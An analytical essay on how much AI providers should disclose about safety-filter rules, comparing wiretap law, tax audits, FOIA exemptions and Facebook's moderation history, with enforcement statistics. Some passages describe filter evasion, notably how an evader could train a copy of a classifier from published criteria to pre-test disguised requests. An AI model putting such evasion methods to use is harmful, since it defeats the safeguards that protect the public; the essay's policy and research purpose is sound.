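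Later that month, researchers at Amazon reported the prompting technique that led Anthropic to widen its safety margin. Their method could matter without being universal, since an attacker looking for flaws in one company's software doesn't need answers on other subjects. Anthropic didn't publish its detailed list of cybersecurity tasks until July, after they had reported the technique, so the list can't have helped them.

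### The missing before-and-after study

No AI provider or outside researcher appears to have measured how often people evaded a filter before and after the provider published more about it. Anthropic could have done so twice, when it published the cybersecurity list in July 2026 and a fuller description of its biology rules in August. But simply comparing the months before and after either publication would be misleading, because Anthropic changed the filters at around the same time. For example, the 85% drop in biology fallbacks came from a retrained classifier, so it doesn't show how users responded to the description.

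A provider's own count of blocked requests would be a poor measure. The count could fall because evaders gave up, found better disguises, or because honest users learned to word their questions more clearly. Similarly, Zou needed satellite data and the Chilean team needed its own shoppers because the monitors and inspectors recorded only what the people they were watching let them see.

The most direct test would be an experiment in which researchers randomly assign hired testers to read different amounts of a filter's criteria, then have them all attack that filter with the same questions.

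| What testers read before they start | What a higher success rate would indicate |
|---|---|
| Category name only | Baseline for the other groups |
| Category name, rule text and boundary examples | Rule text helps evaders |
| The same, plus the threshold and the filter's error rates | Figures on strictness help evaders |
| The same rule text and examples, plus detection signals | Signals help evaders, and by how much more than rules do |

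The researchers should count only complete forbidden answers as successes. They could publish the detection signals safely if they trained the filter to block something harmless, such as instructions for brewing beer. Testers might put less effort into beer than criminals put into hacking, but prizes would narrow that difference.

The experiment would have to be large if it used the same measure as Anthropic's trial. With a baseline of 1.2%, researchers would need about 2,000 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. An easier target would make the study smaller and cheaper. If 20% of the baseline group and 30% of another group could answer a moderately difficult question, about 300 people in each group would be enough.

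A second set of participants should be honest users with harmless questions close to what the filter blocks, assigned to the same four groups. The researchers could then record how many reword their question successfully, how many give up and how long they take. Without these participants, the study would measure the harm from publication but not the benefit.

A provider could also study the effect of publication on its live product by publishing detailed rules for one category of requests some months before those for another, while leaving both filters unchanged. It could not publish the rules to only some customers, because they would pass them on to the others. There were signs of this kind of spread even in Chile, where 4% of sellers in uninspected markets within 10 km of an inspected one hid or froze their hake, while none did in markets further away.

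Successful evasions on a live service are difficult to count because they are rare. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the filter let 50 harmful ones through, and a random sample of 100,000 allowed requests would contain fewer than one of them on average. The provider would need a slower, stronger classifier to pick out suspicious conversations for people to read, and would have to keep it unchanged throughout the study. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days and uses a stronger classifier to check its monitoring, so it has most of what this would require.

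## Public rules with secret detection

Polluters in the United States and fish sellers in Chile gained more from knowing when and how inspectors checked than from knowing what the law forbade. Their behaviour suggests a compromise for safety filters: the provider publishes what it forbids but keeps secret how it finds violations. Governments have made similar compromises for wiretaps, tax audits and investigators' manuals. The tests that judges and legislators used to decide how much officials could hide help show which parts of a filter a provider can reasonably keep secret.

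### Two audiences for one law

Jeremy Bentham observed that "Let no man steal" and an instruction to judges to hang convicted thieves are two separate laws, because they address different people and command different acts. Lawyers now call the first a conduct rule and the second a decision rule. Bentham thought the decision rule implied the conduct rule, since anyone who hears that judges hang thieves will understand that he must not steal.

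Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, argued that conduct rules, which are addressed to the public, need not match decision rules, which are addressed to officials. He imagined a society in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof chambers, and lawmakers send each chamber only its own rules.

Dan-Cohen's main example is duress, as when a gang threatens a man until he drives its getaway car. Lawmakers want people to resist such threats, but they don't want to punish someone for yielding to pressure the judge might not have withstood either. If everyone hears the same law, a defence of duress may tempt people to give in too easily. With two chambers, lawmakers can tell the public not to commit crimes and tell judges to excuse people who acted under duress.

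No real society can completely keep the public from hearing what officials are told, but Dan-Cohen thought that some messages reach officials more easily than the public. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) suggests that judges could exploit this by announcing that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excusing some ignorant defendants in technical language that few people outside the legal profession understand. Dan-Cohen did not endorse the practice. He considered it compatible with the rule of law but thought it exposed moral dilemmas that the law cannot escape.

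To classify a rule, he asks which chamber lawmakers would want to send it to. An AI provider can classify its criteria the same way. It would send users the rule "Don't ask how to make a toxin more potent" because it wants them to follow it. It would send "Look for accounts that split one question across many conversations" only to its monitoring staff, because evaders who knew about it would spread their questions over more accounts.

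### Wiretaps

In Malone v. United Kingdom (1984), the European Court of Human Rights held that the law must tell citizens in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may listen to their calls, because officials who act in secret can easily act arbitrarily. British police had listened to one of James Malone's telephone calls because they suspected him of handling stolen goods. When he complained, the government argued that the usual requirement that laws be foreseeable made little sense for interception, because a wiretap law doesn't tell the person on the telephone how to behave. The court accepted part of this argument, agreeing that nobody is entitled to foresee when the police will listen to him "so that he can adapt his conduct accordingly".

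English law failed this test even though officials followed detailed procedures, which the government had described in public reports. Nobody could say with reasonable certainty which procedures bound ministers and which they were free to change. Since 1969, the government had twice widened the meaning of "serious crime", one of its conditions for a warrant, without asking Parliament.

Parliament responded with the Interception of Communications Act 1985, which, as Barnett explains, made unauthorised interception a crime and gave ministers a statutory power to issue warrants. The European Court of Human Rights considered the Act in *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008). The Act let a minister authorise the interception of almost any communication between Britain and another country, and required him to make whatever "arrangements" he considered necessary to limit what officials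 read and shared. The government kept these arrangements secret.

The government's defence resembled the security argument for secret filter criteria. A senior official warned that people who knew the arrangements could "adapt their conduct" to make interception less effective, and added that untrained readers would not understand the manuals. The government also pointed out that independent commissioners had read the arrangements and reported that officials followed them. The Court called this review an important safeguard but held that it did not make the scheme clearer to the public, because the commissioners could not reveal what they had reviewed.

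The Court was also unconvinced that publication was dangerous. Germany had a statute with rules on choosing search terms and on storing and deleting what its intelligence service collected, and Britain had since published long extracts from a code of practice. The Court ruled against Britain and repeated a list of six matters that published law must cover. Each of them raises a similar question about an AI provider's monitoring of accounts.

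| What published law must cover | Equivalent question about an AI provider's monitoring |
|---|---|
| Offences that can justify interception | What kinds of suspected misuse lead staff to read a conversation? |
| People whose calls officials may intercept | Which customers and products does monitoring cover? |
| A limit on how long it lasts | How long do extra checks on an account continue? |
| How officials examine, use and store the data | Who reads flagged conversations, and what can they do with them? |
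| Precautions when passing the data on | When does the provider share a conversation with the police or another company? |
| When officials must erase the data | When does the provider delete it? |

A provider could answer all six questions without revealing any detection signals. Anthropic partly answers the last one with its 30-day retention period, while OpenAI's account checks are open-ended, which leaves the third largely unanswered.

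### Tax audits

US tax law is public, but taxpayers can't find out exactly what makes the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audit a return. The tax code, published on govinfo, exempts the standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, from disclosure if the Treasury Secretary determines that releasing them "will seriously impair" enforcement. According to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Congress added this protection during a lawsuit in which judges had ordered the government to release data tapes. Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) reproduces an email from that year in which an IRS lawyer advised colleagues that the protection also covers the score the agency gives an individual return.

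The Secretary's test is easy to meet because the department that wants secrecy also judges whether secrecy is necessary. Someone with inside access can still criticise the method. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined the IRS division that audits small businesses, which selects most returns by their scores. Audits of 1,142 returns with combined losses of at least $100,000 led to an average assessment of $53,183, a higher average than seven of the division's ten audit strategies achieved. TIGTA reported that returns of this type were more productive to audit than those the scoring formula picked. Taxpayers could learn from the report that the IRS might be choosing returns badly, without learning how to avoid an audit.

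An honest taxpayer can tolerate the secret formula because it decides only whose return an examiner reads. The examiner then applies the public law, so a taxpayer who obeyed it owes nothing more, though she may have spent weeks finding receipts.

### Investigators' manuals and secret law

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to US government records, but Exemption 7(E) protects certain records compiled for law enforcement. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the exemption covers investigative "techniques and procedures", and also guidelines whose release "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". For example, a method for investigating suspected tax evaders is a technique, while an instruction to pursue only people who evade more than a certain sum is a guideline.

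Most courts have looked for a risk of circumvention in both cases, though some protect techniques without it. An agency only has to explain logically how disclosure might create that risk, not prove that anyone would evade the law. The federal appeals court in Washington has called this a "relatively low bar". Judges do reject secrecy claims that are too vague to assess or that cover techniques everyone knows about, such as wiretaps. In one case, a judge let border officials withhold arrest figures for individual stations but not for whole regions, because the regional figures wouldn't help anyone plan a crossing.

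Courts have been less tolerant of secret law, meaning unpublished rules that govern the public. In *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981), the D.C. Circuit let the bureau withhold parts of a manual that trained agents in surveillance, because the manual made "no attempt to modify or regulate public behavior" and only taught agents to observe it. The court also reaffirmed the result of a case from three years earlier, in which it had ordered the release of guidelines on when prosecutors should bring charges. One judge had called those guidelines a source of secret law because they could matter as much to a defendant as the statute itself.

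In 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the legal basis of the Crooker decision. Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, had asked the Navy for maps showing how far explosions there might reach. The Navy refused, citing the exemption for "internal personnel rules and practices", which Crooker had extended to any internal record that might help people evade the law. The Supreme Court held that "personnel" refers to matters such as hiring and sick leave. It acknowledged the Navy's strong interest in keeping the maps secret but told the government to use another exemption or ask Congress for a new one. The circumvention test survives in Exemption 7(E) because Congress wrote it there in 1986.

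| | What the public must be able to learn | What officials may hide | Test for secrecy | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cases on interception | When officials may intercept and how they handle the results | Whose calls they will intercept, and when | Whether the published law still shows the limits of officials' power | Judges |
| US audit selection | Tax law | Selection standards and the data behind them | Whether disclosure would "seriously impair" enforcement | The Treasury Secretary |
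| Exemption 7(E) | Well-known techniques | Other techniques, and guidelines that would help people evade the law | Whether release could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention | The agency, then judges if someone sues |

In all of these areas, the secret criteria help officials watch people or let some of them off, but don't forbid anything that the public law allows. A case about riflescopes shows how judges react when a secret criterion does forbid something. The US government prosecuted a man named Pulungan for trying to export riflescopes without a licence. Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* (2009) explains that he believed he was breaking an embargo that did not exist, and that the Seventh Circuit appeals court refused to treat this as knowledge of the licence requirement. The requirement depended on an official's decision to classify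 the scope as military equipment. The court compared making a classification by "unspecified criteria" and keeping it in a desk drawer until trial to the tactics of totalitarian regimes.

### What fits a safety filter

Category names belong with the public rules and most detection signals with the secret methods. The limits on Exemption 7(E) apply here too, at least by analogy. A provider gains little by hiding that it checks for ciphers or role-play, because anyone who has read about jailbreaks expects those checks. It can still keep secret which ciphers its classifier handles badly.

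The Crooker court's distinction between regulating and observing also explains what went wrong with the safeguard Anthropic hid in June 2026. A wiretap does not change what the caller hears, so the police can keep it secret while they investigate, but Anthropic's safeguard would have changed the answers users received. Monitoring after an answer is sent is closer to a wiretap, so the case for keeping its timing secret is stronger.

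### The safety margin as a hidden conduct rule

Anthropic doesn't want to stop programmers from debugging their code, so by Dan-Cohen's test the safety margin is a decision rule, addressed to the classifier and not to users. But a programmer whose debugging questions keep getting blocked will stop asking them, just as he would if Anthropic had forbidden them.

In Dan-Cohen's duress example, the secret rule is more lenient than the public one, and he notes that nobody is likely to complain when an expected punishment never comes. The safety margin, however, is stricter than the published rule. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, police who quietly ignore drivers doing 105 do no harm to anyone who obeys the sign, but a camera that quietly fines drivers doing 90 punishes people for obeying it. Those drivers could fairly say that the real limit was lower and that the sign should show it.

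Because of the margin, a user who gets a refusal also can't tell whether she asked for something forbidden or for something harmless that the provider blocks as a precaution. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whom Dan-Cohen discusses, raised a similar objection to describing law only as instructions to officials. A fine and a tax would then look the same, since officials collect money in both cases, even though a fine responds to a breach of duty.

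She can't work it out from the general policy either, because the margin varies between models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists only prohibited and high-risk uses as blocked on those models. On Fable 5, Anthropic also blocks many requests it considers low-risk.

Keeping the margin secret doesn't work well, because a filter shows users the outcome of every request they send. Dan-Cohen concedes in a footnote that people in his imaginary society might guess the decision rules from patterns of outcomes. People who send the most requests, including evaders with disposable accounts, learn the most. A student who asks about poisons twice a term learns almost nothing, so secrecy hides the margin best from the people it affects by mistake.

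Tax audits burden honest people too, and much more than a block that sends a single question to a weaker model. But an audit ends with an examiner applying the public law, while a filter's score is usually the final decision. Where the stakes are higher, a provider could copy the tax system by suspending an account only after a person has compared the conversations with the published rules. An attacker could keep working during the review, so the provider might have to restrict the account in the meantime. It could tell the user that the restriction is temporary and let her respond.

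### Telling users about the margin

At a minimum, a provider can announce that the margin exists, as Anthropic has done. Users then know that a refusal doesn't prove they broke a rule. But the announcement doesn't help them predict which requests will be refused, and it gives the provider an excuse for every mistake. If a biologist complains that a plainly harmless question was refused, the provider can always say it fell within the margin.

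Publishing a rough block rate would make it harder for a provider to be evasive. Suppose a provider states that it blocks about 40% of requests to scan public systems for known flaws. A security analyst with 20 such requests should expect about eight to fail. If the blocks are independent, the chance that all 20 get through is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000, so she should have another tool ready before she starts. The rate is less useful for a single request. It could also mislead her if her 20 requests are nearly identical, because the filter would then probably block almost all of them or almost none.

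An evader couldn't use the figure to work out how their own request would score, and a category-wide rate resembles the regional arrest figures that border officials had to release. The stronger objections concern upkeep and incentives. When Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August 2026, any earlier figure would immediately have become badly wrong, so each one needs a date and a model name. Published rates would also let customers choose the provider with the narrowest margin. That would push companies to remove needless blocks, but it might also tempt them to loosen filters that ought to be strict. Also publishing the rates of missed attacks would reduce that temptation, but those rates are closer to information that helps evaders.

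Examples of harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway would help individual users most. A provider could write, "We consider it harmless to check your own company's servers for published flaws, but Fable 5 currently blocks most such requests." An analyst who read this would not waste time rewording her question or conclude that she had done something wrong.

Evaders could learn from the same sentence that server checks make a poor disguise and choose another. This matters little for common examples, because they could discover it with a few requests. It matters more for unusual ones, so a provider should choose examples that many honest users already run into. Retraining the classifier can also make the examples out of date. Before each release, engineers could run many rewordings of every published example through the new version and correct the public text where the results had changed.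 If they tested only the published sentences, they might miss that the filter now handles similar requests quite differently.

The provider can also avoid penalizing users merely for blocks caused by the filter's margin. It can tell everyone who is blocked that a block may be a precaution and doesn't by itself mean a violation, roughly as OpenAI's notice for withheld content already does. It can then base suspensions on what a reviewer finds in the conversations. This is safer than promising that blocks on harmless requests will never count towards suspension, which would let an evader test the filter freely with requests that look harmless. Telling users which blocks came from the margin would also show an evader how close he had come.

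### When the rule text trains the detector

American tax law and the IRS's scoring formula are separate documents, so Congress could protect the formula and the data behind it without hiding any tax rules. But users need a filter's constitution to know what the provider forbids, and engineers use the same document to generate the examples that train the classifier.

An evader with the full text of the criteria could build a rough copy of the filter. He could use an openly available model to write examples for each entry, train a classifier on them, and test thousands of disguised requests on his own computer. He would then send the provider only the ones that got past his copy, avoiding the charges, warnings and suspensions that come with testing on the live filter.

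The evader's copy of the filter would be imperfect because he would start from a different model and different examples. A disguise that fooled several copies might still have a better chance of passing the real filter than an untested one. But he could build a cruder copy without the constitution by asking a model to write its own rules against chemical weapons. The real text mostly adds detail about the exemptions, such as which kinds of ordinary chemistry the provider trained the filter to allow. Those details would help him choose a disguise, but they are also what a chemist with a harmless question most wants to read.

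A provider could publish the constitution but withhold the generated examples, the list of disguises used in training, and any line that describes a detection signal rather than forbidden content. American agencies often release manuals with protected passages removed. But the public version can drift from the working one, much as the British government changed what "serious crime" meant in practice. To limit this, the provider could produce the public version from the working text, mark each omission, and publish each change with its date.

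Readers would still have to trust that the omitted lines contained only signals. When an American agency can't describe a secret technique without revealing it, a judge may read the documents in private. An outside reviewer could do the same for a filter and report whether any omitted line forbids something the public text allows. But *Liberty* shows the limit of this solution, because users can't learn the rules from a reviewer's approval of the omitted lines.

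## Community guidelines and enforcement reports on platforms

Social networks had to decide how much of their rulebooks to publish long before AI companies did. Until 2018, Facebook showed users a short set of rules and gave its moderators a much longer one. That year, it published a close copy of the longer version. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done the same with the rule text of a live filter, so Facebook's history is the nearest guide to what might happen if they did.

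### Facebook's two rulebooks

In Facebook's early years, moderators relied on instinct. One of them, Charlotte Willner, recalled that they removed anything that "makes you feel bad in your gut". By 2009 the moderators had a one-page list of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", with no explanation of why.

Dave Willner joined a new team of moderation specialists that November and wrote a replacement of about 15,000 words. He reasoned that forty moderators told to delete racist posts would disagree about which posts were racist, so a usable rule had to describe something they could all see. He explained that you can tell people to delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of ugly clothes.

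The company needed such rules because it was hiring moderators around the world. When it trained a team in India, it gave them a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual. The list ended with an instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, the team was deleting photos of open-mouthed kissing.

Facebook also used a checklist to judge threats. Moderators removed a threat if it specified at least three of four things: a time, a place, a method and a target. The checklist was easy to apply, but publishing one is risky because a bully who knew it could name his victim and his weapon, leave out the time and place, and keep his post up.

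Some of Facebook's internal moderation rules have leaked. In 2012, a worker at one of its contractors released a manual that banned pictures of internal organs but allowed crushed heads as long as no insides showed. In May 2017, the Guardian reported on more than 100 internal manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. The rules required moderators to delete "Someone shoot Trump", because he was a head of state, but allowed advice on how to break a woman's neck, which Facebook didn't consider a credible threat.

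Facebook published its guidelines eleven months later. Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, wrote that this would help people understand where the company drew the line on nuanced issues and let outsiders suggest improvements. She said the public text now closely matched the one reviewers used, and promised a searchable archive of later changes. Facebook also let users appeal the removal of individual posts for the first time, starting with posts removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence.

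Bickert didn't mention evasion, either as a risk or as a reason for the earlier secrecy. Facebook had little left to protect, since anyone who wanted to evade the rules could have read the leaked manuals. The guidelines described forbidden posts in detail, but Facebook disclosed little about how it detected them, which also affected what happened to a post. Bickert wrote only that it used artificial intelligence and reports from users.

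Facebook has kept the guidelines public ever since, which suggests that it didn't find the damage serious. This is weak evidence, though, because withdrawing them would have embarrassed a company that had just promised openness.

### The list that stayed secret

Facebook published its other rules but refused to name the "dangerous" organisations and people it bans from its services. It also restricts what everyone else may write about them.

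In October 2020, a user tried to criticize Donald Trump's presidency by posting a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Facebook removed the post because Goebbels was on its list of dangerous individuals and its reviewers treated quoting a listed person as support unless the user made clear that it wasn't. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions. The Board found that the public rules didn't explain how Facebook treated quotations, didn't give clear examples of "praise" and "support", and didn't name anyone on the list. Facebook also seems not to have told the user which rule the post broke.

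In January 2021, the board overturned the removal and asked Facebook to publish the list, or at least some examples. In Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*, the company agreed to define its terms but not to publish the names. It first wanted to be sure that publishing them wouldn't help "bad actors" evade enforcement or endanger its staff. That June, it published definitions of "praise", "substantive support" and "representation", and explained that the list had three tiers with different restrictions.

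On 12 October 2021, The Intercept's *Revealed* reproduced Facebook's leaked list of dangerous individuals and organisations. The list had more than 4,000 names, including Islamic State commanders, drug cartels, over 200 musical acts, a medical university developing Iran's Covid-19 vaccine and the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, defended the secrecy, calling the field "an adversarial space" and citing evasion and legal risk. Facebook gave The Intercept no details of any specific threat to its staff.

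Nearly 1,000 of the names on Facebook's list came from a list of terrorists that the US Treasury publishes, so Facebook was hiding names that anyone could look up. Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* also disputed the legal argument. Facebook's list included hundreds of groups that the US government had never designated, and the law doesn't require platforms to remove praise even of designated groups.

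Once the list leaked, people outside Facebook could see and criticise how the company classified groups. Most of the groups under the strictest restrictions were Middle Eastern or South Asian, while hundreds of mostly white American militias were in the most lenient tier. Facebook denied treating the militias leniently for political reasons. It said it sorted groups by their behaviour and had put more than 250 white supremacist groups in the strictest tier.

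The leak also exposed possible mistakes in enforcement. According to Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021), some Oromo users complained that they couldn't mention the Oromo Liberation Army. Facebook had listed it as a "violent non-state actor", a tier whose published rules allowed praise of a group's non-violent actions. If the users were right, moderators were enforcing a stricter rule than the public one. Before the leak, the users couldn't have known which tier applied.

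Facebook's worry about evasion was more plausible for the listed organisations than for the people discussing them. An Ethiopian journalist would use the list to learn what she may write, while a charity that secretly raises money for an armed group could use it to check whether Facebook has found out. Facebook could have prevented such checks by withholding the names of front organisations and publishing only the well-known groups. Those groups account for most of what honest users want to discuss, and their leaders are unlikely to be surprised that they are listed.

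Nobody appears to have measured whether listed groups evaded the policy more often after the leak. In June 2023, Meta, formerly Facebook, was still "assessing feasibility" of a public list. It had defined its terms as the Oversight Board requested, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Goebbels quote* (2024). But in a later case, the board had to ask for another internal definition, of "references" to dangerous groups. When a company publishes its rules in response to complaints, gaps tend to remain until someone complains about them.

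An AI provider has a similar list if its biology filter covers named pathogens and toxins. Governments already publish lists of the most dangerous ones, so a provider that used those lists could say so at no risk. It would have a better case for withholding an entry it added because it noticed a new danger.

### Tracing a change of policy

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta's public archive showed the old and new wording side by side, so readers could see exactly what had changed. Within hours, journalists reported that the company had dropped a ban on calling women household objects and now allowed users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Meta had also deleted a sentence saying that hateful speech may promote violence offline.

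The headline announcement included none of these details. Without the archive, outsiders would have had to infer them from the posts that stayed up, as researchers did with Instagram's restricted hashtags. The archive let critics object to particular words and supporters check whether Meta had done what it promised.

Readers of the public text still couldn't tell how moderators would apply it. Within days, journalists obtained training material that listed "Trans people are immoral" among the newly permitted sentences. Readers learned more about the change from those examples than from the revised definitions. The archive also gave no one a say in the changes. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had assessed their effect on human rights.

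Researchers have also used public rules for broader comparisons. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) collected and coded the rules of 13 services, including Facebook, TikTok and WhatsApp, so that others could compare them. The rules kept changing, so the collection was only a snapshot.

AI providers could keep such an archive without publishing more than they do now. If Anthropic kept every dated version of its list of cybersecurity tasks online, a security company could check whether a newly blocked task had been moved to a stricter group or was blocked because the classifier had been retrained.

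### What visible rules change

Most people never read a platform's rules, so publication may do little unless users see a rule when they need it. J. Nathan Matias tested this in 2019 on Reddit's science forum, which had about 13 million subscribers. In a randomised experiment covering 2,190 discussions, software posted the forum's rules at the top of some discussions but not others. Where the rules were displayed, newcomers' comments were more than 8 percentage points more likely to comply, and about 70% more newcomers took part.

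Posting the rules apparently reassured people who would otherwise have stayed away, but it may also have made more work for the moderators. Suppose 100 newcomers comment on a discussion without posted rules, and 45 of them break one. If posting the rules cuts the rate to 37% but attracts 170 newcomers, about 63 of them will break a rule. If the forum published only the number of comments it removed, the experiment would look like a failure.

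In 2019, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that, after a removal, users who received an explanation were less likely to have a later post removed than users who did not. Explanations from software worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study was not a randomised experiment, and moderators may choose to explain removals to people who seem willing to learn, so the explanations probably account for only part of the difference.

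Explanations may also affect bystanders. In 2024, Jhaver, Himanshu Rathi and Koustuv Saha compared users of two large Reddit forums who had seen someone else receive an explanation with similar users who hadn't. Those who had seen one later posted more. The finding supports Matias's result on participation, although matching similar users can't rule out every difference between the groups.

These studies show that honest newcomers adjust when they know a rule. They show much less about determined evaders, who would be a small share of people joining a discussion about science. Reddit users also have a reason to comply because they want other people to read their comments, whereas someone who asks an AI model about toxins mostly wants the answer and may go elsewhere if she learns that the filter blocks it.

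Still, the results suggest an easy improvement. An AI provider could show a two-line summary of its biology rules when a conversation first turns to the subject, before it blocks anything. The provider could test this with Matias's design by showing the summary in a random half of these conversations and leaving the filter unchanged.

### Enforcement reports and what they can hide

People can't tell from a company's rules how often it enforces them or how often it makes mistakes in doing so, so most large platforms publish regular enforcement reports. Facebook published its first in May 2018, three weeks after its guidelines.

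| Figure | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Posts removed or accounts suspended | Whether violations rose, detection improved or mistakes multiplied |
| Prevalence | The share of all views that went to forbidden posts | How harmful each view was, and changes in what the company forbids |
| Error rate | The share of decisions that a second check found wrong | Whether the errors were wrongful removals or missed violations |
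| Appeals | Complaints about decisions | Mistaken decisions that nobody contested |
| Reversals | Decisions that the company or an outside body changed | Why the decision changed, and how contested cases differ from the rest |

Prevalence solves the main problem with counts. It doesn't depend on how many posts a company catches, so it can't improve merely because the company stops looking. To estimate it, Facebook samples what people see and has reviewers label the sample. In late 2020, Facebook reported that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech.

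The measured prevalence of hate speech depends on how the platform defines it. Some posts that Facebook would have counted in 2024 no longer qualified under its January 2025 rules, so measured prevalence could fall even if people saw the same posts. For the first quarter after the change, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as before. It also reported that bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Readers need the archive of rules to interpret either figure.

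Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that moderation on this scale always produces errors, so a company should decide openly which errors it prefers and how many it will accept. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show which errors a company has chosen to accept. In the first section's example of 10 million requests, the filter classified about 99.5% correctly, but 98% of the requests it blocked were harmless.

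Reversal rates can mislead too, although they look more objective because someone else checks the decision. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, settles disputes between Europeans and social networks. By August 2025, it had made over 1,500 decisions, more than three-quarters of them against the platform (Appeals Centre Europe, 2025). These losses include cases the platform lost by default because it never sent the disputed post, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Some of those removals may have been correct.

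People also choose which decisions to contest. A user who knows he posted a threat rarely appeals, so the cases that reach an appeals body contain more mistakes than the rest, and the rate of three-quarters can't apply to all removals. Appeals Centre Europe received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, but its *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content needed to review them.

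### Duties to explain and report

In 2018, civil society groups and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles as a minimum standard for platforms. They asked companies to publish the number of posts removed and accounts suspended, tell affected users which rule they broke, and give them a meaningful appeal. A 2021 revision added requests for information about automated systems, including their main criteria and accuracy. Several large platforms endorsed the original principles, but compliance was voluntary.

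The European Union's Digital Services Act makes similar duties binding. Companies must explain in their terms of service, in clear and plain language, what they restrict and how they use algorithms to moderate. When a platform removes or restricts a user's content, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" that identifies the rule and whether software made the decision. Platforms must also publish regular reports, which according to the European Commission have to include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation.

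Reports in a common format are easier to compare. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a template that breaks down figures by type of content, country and month, and records whether appeals succeeded. Maynard has used the resulting files to build a public dashboard covering 22 large platforms and two search engines.

Online platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) says that researchers can use the database to measure what platforms do and that publicity encourages fairer moderation. But a large amount of data can still explain little. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly followed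 the required format and that many records were inconsistent, most of all those from X, formerly Twitter. They also found discrepancies between the database and the companies' own reports.

The database also can't include the posts themselves. Each record gives the rule and the type of content, so a researcher can count removals for hate speech but can't tell which were mistakes. A public database of blocked AI requests would have the same weakness if it left out the requests, and including them would expose users' private questions and help evaders learn which ways of disguising a request had failed.

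European law covers chatbots only in part. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This brings extra duties from January 2027, when OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks, submit to audits and give some researchers access to data. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on web search, which many conversations don't use. They think the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess, though the Commission hasn't settled this. Anthropic reports on only some features of Claude's website, and it has far fewer European users than the threshold for the extra duties.

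The EU's Digital Services Act was written for posts that other people can see, not for questions to an AI model, so it remains unclear whether the Act entitles a biologist to a statement of reasons when a filter blocks their question.

American governments have less power to demand such reports, because the Constitution protects companies from having to express opinions. A 2022 California law required large social networks to publish their terms of service and to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment, and how they enforced their rules on them. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies take positions on politically contested questions. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce that requirement,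 but the law still requires the networks to publish their terms of service.

Courts have also disagreed about whether a state may require an explanation for each removal. In 2022, an appeals court blocked a Florida law that required a thorough rationale, noting that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter and that each violation could cost a platform up to $100,000. Another appeals court upheld a milder Texas requirement. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and told the courts to reconsider whether such requirements would unduly burden the platforms' expression.

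These cases would make some disclosure requirements for AI providers easier to defend than others. Reporting the number of blocked cybersecurity requests means disclosing a fact about a product, while a law requiring a provider to explain whether it treats a political claim as misinformation looks much more like the one that X defeated. Explaining each block would also be less of a burden than it was for YouTube, since a filter already produces a category with its verdict. Companies could still publish more voluntarily.

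### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic publishes totals for banned accounts twice a year. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers January to June 2026, and the earlier rows below come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
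| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

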